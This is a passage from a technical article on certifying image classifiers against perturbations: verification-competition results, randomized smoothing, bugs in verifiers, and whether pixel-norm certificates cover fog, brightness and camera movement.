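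The traffic-sign networks did worst. Their designers restricted most of the weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and power. Two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The proposers took three photographs per network and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps. The winner found a counterexample in 36 of the 45 instances, usually within seconds, and no tool proved robustness in any of them. Nine photographs are a small sample, but the results show that high accuracy on held-out images implies little about stability.

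One benchmark in the competition's smaller extended track has about 1.2 million input values, as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Four tools found counterexamples for all six of its instances, so the competition contains no proof at that input size.

### Certified accuracy after robust training

Most of these benchmarks test selected images, but the same report also gives certified accuracy over a whole test set for six image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained them to be easy to certify, using a method that builds interval bounds into the training loss. Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

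On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, the standard network classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at radius 2/255. The same design trained for radius 8/255 scored 57.2% and 35.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 41.2% and 27.8% at radius 1/255. The largest radius, 8/255, lets each pixel value change by about 3% of the full range.

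The time limit affects these numbers too. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 classified more unaltered images correctly (85.4%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.3%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the standard one. If all of those images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so these results don't show which is more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, accounting for about 35 days of computing.

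### ImageNet and randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with larger networks because it uses only their outputs on noisy copies of an image. In recent versions, a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures, removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies this to a large pretrained classifier that correctly labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet validation images.

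A large certified radius requires heavy noise, because the noise level σ caps the radius. But heavy noise hides detail, so it fails to certify some images that lighter noise would have certified at a small radius. The best σ also differs from image to image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The proof requires σ to be constant throughout the certified ball, so the method also certifies the choice of σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the total permitted error probability is the sum of those for the two certificates.

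Sun and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier work at Euclidean radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, using about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. A relative gain of 17.1% would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to about 47%, for example. The radii are still small for images of this size, since even 1.5 does not quite cover a change of 1/255 in every pixel value.

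The accuracy that can be certified at a given radius also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method. The gain comes from training the classifier on cases where the denoiser misjudges the noise. Digits are simple shapes on a plain background, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for street scenes.

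Published ImageNet figures also tend to be based on few images. Certifying all 50,000 validation images would take about 64 days at the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed in 2019. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* certifies 250 images, each from a different class. With 250 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

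### Why the limits are hard to move

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and one of the competition's benchmarks shows why. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it by turning logical formulas into networks. A formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) satisfies all of them. A network can express this with one neuron per clause and two per variable. For the clause above, the neuron

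ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable x between 0 and 1, the expression

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 at both ends and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 rules out fractional values. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such formula, which no known method is.

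This theorem concerns the worst case. Alpha-beta-CROWN resolved all 100 of Manino's instances, which had up to 100 variables. Networks trained on images may be easier or harder to verify than those instances, and the theorem does not establish which.

Relaxations avoid the search but have their own limit. In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never falls below 0 for x between −1 and 1, yet the best choice of lines gave a lower bound of only −0.25. The smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains the graph of a single ReLU over such a range is a triangle. Using both exact triangles still gives −0.25, because at x = 0 they allow the first ReLU to return 0 and the second to return 0.25. No method that encloses each neuron in a separate convex region can prove a better bound here, however long it runs. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

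The same geometry explains why a larger radius is much harder to certify. If a neuron's input can range from −w to w, the top edge of the triangle lies w/2 above the ReLU at zero, so doubling the range doubles the error. A larger radius also leaves more neurons unstable, and the errors from each layer carry over into the next.

A verifier can get past the barrier by describing neurons jointly or by branching, but both require much more computation. On the digit-reading network in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, the fast linear verifier alone certified 14% of the images, and the slow semidefinite verifier certified 22%. According to the paper, even a robust network can score poorly under one kind of bound if it was trained to do well under another.

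Robust training avoids part of the difficulty by producing networks for which the bounds are tight, but these networks are less able to fit the data. The fall in accuracy from 83.5% to 57.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images shows how large the loss can be. Some loss is unavoidable because, as Tobler and colleagues note, no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, since its answer has to change somewhere between one class and the next.

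### When the proof tools are wrong

All these figures assume that the verifier works correctly. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate, a new tool, had 955 such answers, largely because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and the winner had one. The published counts do not separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples. This difference matters a lot for safety because a false proof looks the same as a true one, whereas anyone can expose a bad counterexample by running the network on it once.

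The counts also do not reveal every false proof. SobolBox, another entrant, runs the network on many sample inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it has found does not violate that property. Its developer states that such answers are unsound. The organisers still credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two errors, because they count a proof as false only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

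Benchmarks with known answers help close this gap. The formulas behind Manino's networks have known solutions, and one simple tool gave 14 wrong answers on those networks. SoundnessBench, from the winning team, contains networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT received eight of its penalties on SoundnessBench, and alpha-beta-CROWN received its only penalty there.

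The verifier vibecheck scored best on SoundnessBench and came second overall, with 3,108 resolved instances and no incorrect answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, so an AI agent can evidently produce a competitive verifier. The absence of incorrect answers is encouraging, but, as with the other verifiers, a false proof would not be counted as incorrect if no rival refuted it.

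Certifiers outside the competition have also had serious bugs. Tobler and colleagues examined a published program by Leino and colleagues that uses a network's Lipschitz constant to certify images. They trained an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. These changes cancel out, so the network behaved essentially as before, but the program computed a constant that was far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified as robust.

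They found two more flaws. The program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, even though the slightest change could make one class score highest. Rounding could also reduce the constant to exactly 0 for networks with very small weights.

In response, Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematically that code meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. The checked specification rules out all three flaws, but the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the proof doesn't cover some rounding problems. They also cite an estimate that formally verifying a program takes about ten times the effort of writing it.

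Rounding in the deployed network remains a separate problem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in its 32-bit implementation. Tools that analyse the actual code could catch such effects, but they do not scale well to large networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines this problem for Lipschitz certificates.

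The networks that Szász and colleagues built to exploit rounding contain a hidden switch that responds to the order or precision of the arithmetic, so a network can behave normally under one set of conditions and misclassify most inputs under another. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed behaviour correctly. A proof should therefore cover the arithmetic of the computer in the car. The result does not mean that ordinary rounding often overturns certificates, because such a network requires an attacker who knows the target hardware. Szász and colleagues knew of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies at random. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because engineers can bound its rounding error.

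The competition organisers have changed their rules because of rounding. In earlier editions, a counterexample could miss the limits slightly, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the limits exactly. If the output meets them only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers no longer use that counterexample to penalise a rival's proof.

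In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to supply a proof that a separate program can check. For branch and bound, such a proof could list the branches and the reason each one is safe. The checker would confirm that the branches cover the whole perturbation set and that each reason holds, without repeating the search. Whether people or an AI agent wrote the verifier, users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much smaller.

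## Does a certificate against small pixel changes protect against weather, light or camera movement?

For the most part it does not, because weather, light and camera movement change an image far more than today's certificates allow. Take the smoothing radius of 1.16 from the earlier example. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the sun comes out and every value rises by the same amount b, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between the old image and the new one is

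distance = √150,528 · b ≈ 388·b.

Setting this equal to 1.16 gives b ≈ 0.003, or about three quarters of a grey level on the usual scale of 255, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The same certificate would allow 134 of the values to change by a tenth of the full range, as long as all the others stayed the same. But natural effects tend to alter most of the image at once, and the small changes add up.

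The table shows the same calculation for other changes. The haze mixes one part white into nine parts of a scene whose average pixel value is 0.5. The camera shift moves a single vertical edge between black and white sideways by one pixel.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | Largest change in any value, in grey levels | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every value one grey level brighter | 1 | 1.5 |
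| Light haze | up to 25.5 | at least 19 |
| Every value brighter by a tenth of the full range | 25.5 | 39 |
| Camera shift of one pixel | 255 | 26 |

Few people would notice the camera shift, yet under the maximum norm it is as large as a change can be.

Larger Euclidean radii don't help much. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certified accuracy on ImageNet for radii up to 3.5, where accuracy is 10%. A radius of 3.5 covers a uniform brightness change of only 2.3 grey levels. Covering a change of a tenth of the full brightness range would take a radius of 39. Because the certified radius is limited to about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, that standard deviation would have to be about ten times the whole range from black to white, which would completely obscure the picture.

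The maximum norm suits brightness changes better, because it lets every pixel value change at once. A radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight grey levels, but even light haze causes a change three times that large. At this radius, the CIFAR-10 network described above had a certified accuracy of 35.5% on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

### Why a larger ball does not solve the problem

The white letters of a stop sign might have a value of 0.9 by day and 0.1 at night, so a ball around the daytime photograph needs a radius of at least 0.8 under the maximum norm to include the night image. But at a radius of only 0.5, the ball around every image already contains the same plain grey picture, because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. A network certified as correct on both a stop sign and a speed limit sign at that radius would have to classify the grey picture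 as both, so all the images it can be certified on must belong to one class. This limit applies to any classifier, so it would remain even if verifiers were much faster and could handle any radius.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, illustrate the same difficulty with a photograph of a rose hip. They add noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation, each with a maximum-norm size of 240/255, and the picture still shows a rose hip. Another change of the same size turns it into a picture of something else. A ball that includes the blurred picture also includes this one, so a network that gave the same answer throughout the ball would get this one wrong. They propose measuring a change by how far it moves the image towards training images of other classes. This separates harmless changes from harmful ones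 better than a norm does, but they use it to attack networks, not to certify them.

Most images in a very large ball are also impossible for a camera to form, because each pixel may vary independently of its neighbours, and nearly all of them look like static. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, point out that a ball big enough to contain a change of viewpoint does not account for the constraints that geometry places on the image, and that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything. Their sketch of the space of images puts noise and changes in hue and brightness inside the ball, and viewpoint changes, lens flare and snow outside it. The arithmetic above suggests that brightness changes belong inside only when they are very slight.

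### Do robust networks cope better with bad weather anyway?

A certificate might still be useful evidence about fog if networks that resist small pixel changes also resist large natural ones. Researchers have looked for this effect in networks trained in two ways. Certified training, described above, builds provable bounds into the training. Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and teaches the network to classify the altered version correctly, which usually makes the network harder to fool but gives no proof of robustness.

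Early results conflicted. Much of this work used ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, copies of two standard photograph collections with fog, blur, noise and similar effects added by software. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that adversarial training under the maximum norm can make networks much worse on such images, especially those with fog or low contrast. Two earlier studies had found improvements, but on smaller images. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. Pre-training on more data, or without labels, improved natural robustness.

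Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured the average certified radius of smoothed classifiers around images that were already corrupted, counting wrong answers as a radius of zero. The classifiers held up fairly well under noise, pixelation and compression, which alter fine detail. But the average radius fell by up to 54% under fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, which change slowly across the picture. Other networks trained for robustness stayed accurate on these images, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. When Sun and colleagues added wave patterns of a fixed Euclidean size to clean images, the classifiers again handled fine ripples better than broad ones. Training on images with a wider mix of such patterns reduced the problem, so the weakness seems to come from how people train smoothed classifiers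 rather than from smoothing itself. More adversarial search during training is apparently not enough, since *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that one method of that kind did not raise average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C above plain training with noise.

The best comparison for networks with deterministic certificates is by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*. They trained digit and photograph classifiers by several certified and adversarial methods, then tested them on corruptions absent from the training data. On the digits, certified training helped networks keep a larger share of their accuracy under some corruptions but sharply reduced that share under others. Both certified and adversarial training failed when brightness changed. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not consistently perform better on corrupted images.

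The share of accuracy kept under corruption is also a generous measure for certified networks, because it ignores their lower accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network of Mao and colleagues was right on 91.3% of clean images, and their most accurate certified network at 8/255 was right on 54.3%. Even if corruption did not reduce the certified network's accuracy, the ordinary network would still be slightly more accurate if it kept only 60% of its own.

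*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) examined tasks closer to those of a car. It compared 76 networks that label every pixel and 61 object detectors, recording each one's worst score under attack and worst score under corruption. For the pixel-labelling networks, the two scores were positively but not strongly related when the attacks were limited by the Euclidean norm. Attacks under the maximum norm defeated almost all of these networks, so they could not reveal any relation. The detectors showed no visible relation, but their worst corruption scores were so low that this result is hard to interpret. Accuracy on clean images predicted the detectors' performance under corruption much better than attack scores did. The study compares existing models that differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of robust training.

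*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training the same network on small images of traffic signs in 14 classes, averaging each result over five runs. In the heaviest rain, accuracy was 57.9% after ordinary training and 54.0% after adversarial training against pixel changes with a radius of 8/255. For both networks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was above 30 percentage points. The researchers also trained networks on images altered by a generative model of snow and rain. Training against the worst rain this model could produce gave 62.8% accuracy, rising to 70.2% when the training used milder rain. The comparison favours these networks because they had seen the kind of weather in the test, but it still suggests that training against rain is more useful for handling rain than training against small pixel changes.

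*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) adds that the details of adversarial training matter. It compared full adversarial training with a method that adjusts only some of a large network's parameters, using three sets of corrupted images and two sets of photographs from new sources. The method lost a smaller share of accuracy than full adversarial training on three of the five sets. Because this comparison was between robust networks, it doesn't show that they beat ordinary ones. Together, the studies give some reason to expect a robust network to resist noise better than an ordinary one, but none to expect the same for fog, rain or changed light.

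### Are the most certified predictions the safest ones?

A developer might use certificates more modestly, to rank predictions. If one photograph has a certified radius of 1.2 and another 0.3, the answer for the first may also be less likely to change in ordinary use. Scher and Trügler (2022) examined this idea in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*. For each input, they model the changes that might naturally occur as a probability distribution, draw 10,000 samples from it, and measure the share for which the answer stays the same. They compare this share with the distance to the nearest adversarial example, for which a certified radius is a lower bound.

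The two measures can disagree. One input may lie very close to the boundary between two classes, but only in a few directions, while another may lie farther away but have the boundary on many sides. Random changes could push both across the boundary equally often. In tests on flower measurements and radar signals, Scher and Trügler found that the two measures ranked the inputs partly differently, and that how well they agreed depended on the assumed size of the natural changes. These were small problems, with at most 32 input values, and the changes were assumed to be normally distributed noise rather than based on measurements.

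They expect their sampling method to fail for images because images have so many dimensions. This may be too pessimistic, since the error of an estimated probability depends on the number of samples, not the number of pixels. Writing down a realistic distribution for fog or dirt is probably harder.

A little geometry shows how different noise and weather can be. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies 1.16 from the image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every value moves the image by a distance of about 39, far outside the ball. But the noise points in a random direction, and almost none of it is directed at the boundary. The probability that it crosses is

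Φ(−1.16 / 0.1) = Φ(−11.6),

which is less than 1 in 10 to the power 30. A uniform brightness change of 0.1 moves the image just as far, but always in the same direction. If as little as 3% of that movement is directed at the boundary, the answer changes. Real boundaries are curved, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits the finding that smoothed classifiers tolerate noise much better than fog. It also shows that leaving the ball does not imply failure. The certificate simply no longer applies.

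### The dispute over norm-ball certificates

The 2025 survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* concludes that research on defences, including certified ones, deals mainly with norm-bounded attacks and takes too little account of natural variation. Researchers still disagree about whether certificates against norm-bounded attacks are worth having.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the fullest defence of certifying ℓp robustness in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They regard robustness within an ℓp norm ball as a minimal requirement. An adversarial change means nothing to a person, so a network that reacts to it must be using some feature that people would consider irrelevant. They call a network conceptually sound if it does not rely on such features.

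This argument is reasonable for attackers but weaker for weather, because the worst direction in the ball may almost never occur by chance. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes a related point, that features disrupted by tiny adversarial changes are not necessarily fragile under other changes. Robustness also does not guarantee conceptual soundness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title from tests on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers.

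Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, whereas norms at least permit a proof. The objection to a judging network is somewhat weaker for natural effects such as fog, which no attacker controls. For these effects, a developer would also need only a description of the fog or camera rotation, not a general definition of similarity. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers have bounded the angle of a rotation in much the same way as they bound pixel values, and the paper calls norm-ball robustness the bedrock for this work. That is a good reason to value the methods, but it does not extend an existing pixel certificate to rotations.

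A theorem supports applying these certificates to natural changes as well as attacks. Provided that images of different classes are far enough apart, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any changes within the certified radius, whatever their source. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.0% at 2/255 would therefore correctly classify at least about 66% of similar images, less a point or so for sampling error, under any sensor noise within that radius. The theorem requires the starting images to come from the conditions in which the system will be used. If they are all clear photographs, the certified accuracy gives no information about accuracy on foggy ones.

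Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, accept the mathematics but think the word "guarantee" misleads users. A wrong answer can also have a certificate. If an attacker alters an image until the network misclassifies it, the altered image may still receive a certificate, so having one does not distinguish clean images from attacked ones. Cullen and colleagues call this the paradox of detection without distinction.

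Nearly the same paradox applies to weather. A camera in fog never records the clear image, so any certificate the car computes while driving is centred on the foggy image, after the fog may already have changed the answer. Mangal and colleagues point out that if the total change were known to be within the radius, a certificate on the altered image would show that the answer was the same as for the original. Fog changes the image far too much for this to apply.

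Other parts of the criticism matter less without an attacker. Cullen and colleagues warn that published certificates can help an attacker search for weak points, a risk that doesn't arise with weather. They also prove that a certificate in one norm may shrink greatly when converted to another. An attacker can exploit this by choosing the norm, but the loss is the same for natural changes. The brightness calculation at the start of this section is one case of their theorem.

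They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information the method gives a user. A car could treat a run of uncertified frames as a sign that its view had deteriorated, which would fit the shrinking radii that Sun and colleagues measured in fog. But this would be a heuristic, and a network that makes wrong predictions with high confidence in heavy rain would give no warning.

### What does fit inside the ball

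Some natural effects are small enough for a norm ball to represent them properly:

- Faint sensor noise fits. A Euclidean radius of 1.16 covers noise with a standard deviation of up to about three quarters of a grey level on a 224 by 224 image. On a 32 by 32 image, noise of 1.75 grey levels would stay within a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 about 98 times in 100.
- The error from rounding each value to a whole grey level is at most half a level, which is well inside either ball.
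- A slight drift in exposure fits if it stays within about three quarters of a grey level for the Euclidean certificate, or within eight grey levels for the other.
- A faint speck on the lens that changes a patch of six by six pixels by a tenth of the full range has a Euclidean size of 1.04. It fits the Euclidean ball but not the maximum-norm one.

A certificate against small pixel changes does not cover fog, rain, glare, dusk, visible blur or any camera movement that shifts a sharp edge by even a pixel. A developer can certify a network around photographs taken in fog, but the certificate then covers only faint noise added to those photographs. To cover a range of fog densities or camera angles, the developer has to define the perturbation set by how fog or camera movement changes the image.

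## Can certificates be written for natural perturbations directly?

Researchers have produced certificates directly for brightness, blur, rotation, camera movement and a few simulated conditions. The ranges proved so far are mostly small, and every proof depends on how well a formula or program describes what a real camera would record.

In each method, the developer describes the change by a few physical parameters, such as an angle or a blur width, and sets a range for each. Let κ stand for the parameters, B for their permitted range, and G(κ) for the value of one pixel after the change. The perturbation set contains every image that some κ in B produces. A program calculates lower and upper bounds on G(κ) for every pixel, and a verifier then tries to prove that the network's answer stays correct for every image within those bounds.

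The crudest bounds are two fixed numbers per pixel. If every value in a photograph may rise by up to 0.1, fixed bounds let one pixel brighten while its neighbour stays dark, although a brighter sun would brighten both. Expressing each pixel's bounds in terms of κ is better because it lets the verifier account for the pixels changing together. CROWN improved on plain intervals in the two-neuron example for the same reason.

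Having few parameters also makes it practical to split the input. A developer can divide one angle into a hundred small ranges and verify each.

### Brightness, blur and rotation

Brightness and contrast are the easiest case. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, write the change as

new value = ψ·(old value) + φ,

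where ψ sets the contrast and φ the brightness. For a given photograph this is linear in ψ and φ, so a developer can put it in front of the network as an extra layer without any approximation. Two ReLUs per pixel can keep the values between 0 and 1. Haze is also linear if the model mixes every pixel with a fog colour in the same proportion, as *DeepCert* (2021) does.

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and some models allow only a finite number of blurs. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) defines blur as an average over a square whose width is a whole number of pixels and no larger than the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels allows 223 widths, from 2 to 224, so running the network on every blurred version proves the property for that photograph. Checking a finite list is not enough for a real lens, because its blur varies continuously.

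Rotation is harder because pixels move. To compute each pixel in the rotated image, the program finds the point it came from in the original. That point usually lies between four pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of them (bilinear interpolation). As the angle grows, the point moves across the original image, and the computed value rises and falls with the pixels along its path.

Estornell and colleagues describe two earlier ways to bound this curve. Semantify-NN makes the angle an input to the network and propagates bounds through the rotation, which often gives loose bounds. DeepG samples many angles, fits a linear lower and upper bound to each pixel, and refines them until they provably hold over the whole range. Its bounds are much tighter than interval bounds.

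To certify a wide range of angles, the verifier has to split it into smaller pieces. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) rotated images of handwritten digits by up to 40 degrees in either direction and divided that range into 200 pieces of 0.4 degrees each. The verifier proved 82.1% of the pieces, but it proved the whole range for only 15% of the images. One unproved piece is enough to lose the certificate for the full range, although the developer still learns which angles are covered.

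### How to bound a moving camera

Turning a flat picture is not the same as moving the camera that took it. When a camera swings to one side, perspective stretches some parts of the image more than others. Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, handle this for flat surfaces such as traffic signs, road markings and runways. Two views of the same plane are related by a mapping called a homography, which geometry gives exactly:

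H = K·(R − t·nᵀ/d)·K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the rotation, t is the displacement, and n and d give the plane's orientation and distance. The formula turns a pixel into a line of sight, expresses it from the new camera position, and turns it back into a pixel. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and n and d have no effect, so the formula holds for scenes of any shape.

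Take a camera that turns sideways by an angle ψ, a movement known as yaw. A pixel at horizontal position u in the new image comes from this position in the old one:

u₀ = x_c + f·(f·sin ψ + (u − x_c)·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − (u − x_c)·sin ψ)

Here f is the focal length in pixels and x_c is the image centre. At the centre, the formula reduces to x_c + f·tan ψ. With f = 50, a plausible value for an image about 30 pixels wide, one degree of yaw moves the centre by 0.9 pixels and five degrees move it by 4.4. The division produces the perspective effect, which earlier methods for rotating, scaling and shearing flat images could not represent.

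The next step is to bound each pixel's value over the range of angles. Durand and colleagues adapt a procedure for flat transformations from Batten, Zheng and colleagues' *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024). The program divides the range into parts, samples the pixel's value at many angles, and fits a straight line just below the samples in each part. The lower bound at any angle is the highest of these lines. The upper bound is the lowest of the lines fitted in the same way just above the samples.

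So far nothing guarantees the bound, because the true curve may dip below it between two samples. Let J be the amount by which the bound lies above the curve, so that a positive J is an error. If J has Lipschitz constant L, then between two sampled angles ψ₁ and ψ₂

J ≤ ½·(J(ψ₁) + J(ψ₂) + L·(ψ₂ − ψ₁)).

Suppose the bound lies 0.02 below the curve at 0 degrees and 0.01 below it at 1 degree, and L is 0.3 per degree. In between, J could be as high as ½·(−0.02 − 0.01 + 0.3) = 0.135. If the program samples every sixteenth of a degree, the term with L falls from 0.15 to about 0.009, so J can exceed the average of two neighboring samples by only that much. The program keeps splitting the intervals until the possible error exceeds the largest error found by no more than a chosen tolerance. It then lowers the whole bound by the largest error found plus the tolerance, so that the bound is nowhere above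 the curve.

The correction fails if L is too small. Durand and colleagues list an April 2026 fix to the code that added a missing term to L, so this part of the method needs as much scrutiny as the verifier.

### What the homography study found

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the percentage of images certified for one network from each dataset, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and displacements of up to 1 metre.

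| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (turning about the line of sight) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning sideways) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll and sideways movement give the best results. In this model they rotate and shear the picture, and developers often include such changes in training. The displacement figures assume a flat surface under the camera, like the ground, and the effect of moving a metre depends on the camera's assumed height above it. That suits a runway, but sideways movement would make a sign facing the camera slide across the picture rather than shear.

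The certified share falls quickly as the range grows. For the digits, it was 76% at 1 degree of yaw, 57% at 3 degrees, 25% at 5 and 0% at 10.

The zeros for traffic signs are less alarming than they look, because they come from a single network with binary weights, the least accurate of the three in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark. Of the 600 attempts, 178 ran out of time. The others may not show real failures either, because the verifier lets each pixel vary separately between its bounds, so the failing image may be one that no camera movement can produce.

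Durand and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.01 for these benchmarks, which moves each bound outwards by at least 2.5 grey levels, even if the camera hardly moves. In the 2026 competition, no tool proved any of the traffic-sign networks robust to a change of even one grey level. A score of zero was therefore likely however little the camera moved, so it is weak evidence about the effect of camera movement.

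The aviation case is a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help the pilot decide whether to land or go around. Durand and colleagues trained it on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, leaving out those in which it was unclear whether the runway was present. It classified 594 of 656 test images correctly and missed 26 of the 187 visible runways. They augmented the training images with random rotations and perspective distortion but used no robustness objective. The verifier certified 16% of the tested images for displacements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

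The rotation result is easier to understand than the displacement result, because a rotation of one degree can move a picture of this size by nearly a pixel. Moving an aircraft 10 cm when it is 100 metres above the ground shifts the image of the ground by at most about a sixtieth of a pixel. If the experiment used the same tolerance as the benchmarks, the extra 2.5 grey levels may account for many of the missing certificates. The figures show that this network is hard to certify, but not how often a real camera movement would change its answer. Robust training might help, and the study lists it as future work.

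A landing system may also need to estimate its position. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) certifies a limit on the error of this estimate. The limit grows with the spacing between the sampled camera positions and with the networks' Lipschitz constants. The method requires the whole target to be visible in an uncluttered scene. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) certifies estimates of all six coordinates of position and orientation.

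### Scenes with depth

When a camera changes position, near objects shift more in the image than distant ones and may hide them. A homography cannot model this effect, called parallax, so the program needs a three-dimensional description for general scenes.

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) uses a dense point cloud, a large set of measured points with known positions. The method divides the range of camera movement finely enough to account for every value each pixel can take, then passes linear bounds to a verifier. It produces a deterministic proof, but needs less computation than randomized smoothing only when the movements are small.

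Ladner and colleagues describe MetaRoom, the competition benchmark built from the same dataset. Its networks have four or six convolutional layers and sort indoor images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes. The camera may move by only about 0.01 millimetres or turn by only about 0.00025 degrees.

Vibration in a vehicle can easily exceed the benchmark's radii. A camera mount that shakes ten times a second with a peak acceleration of a tenth of gravity moves about 0.25 mm in each direction, 25 times the benchmark's radius for movement. The radius for rotation is 0.00025 degrees, which is less than the
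 turn produced by raising one end of a 10 cm bracket by half a thousandth of a millimetre. If braking tips a car forward by half a degree, the camera turns 2,000 times as far. The benchmark is useful for comparing verifiers, but a proof at these radii gives no practical assurance about a moving vehicle.

A newer approach represents the scene as hundreds of thousands of soft, coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, which software can fit to ordinary photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions and angles. Depth is a particular problem because, if any of several differently coloured blobs could be in front, a naive bound adds their colours together and the pixel may come out white. Li and colleagues rewrite the blending step as comparisons between pairs of blobs, which tightens the bound.

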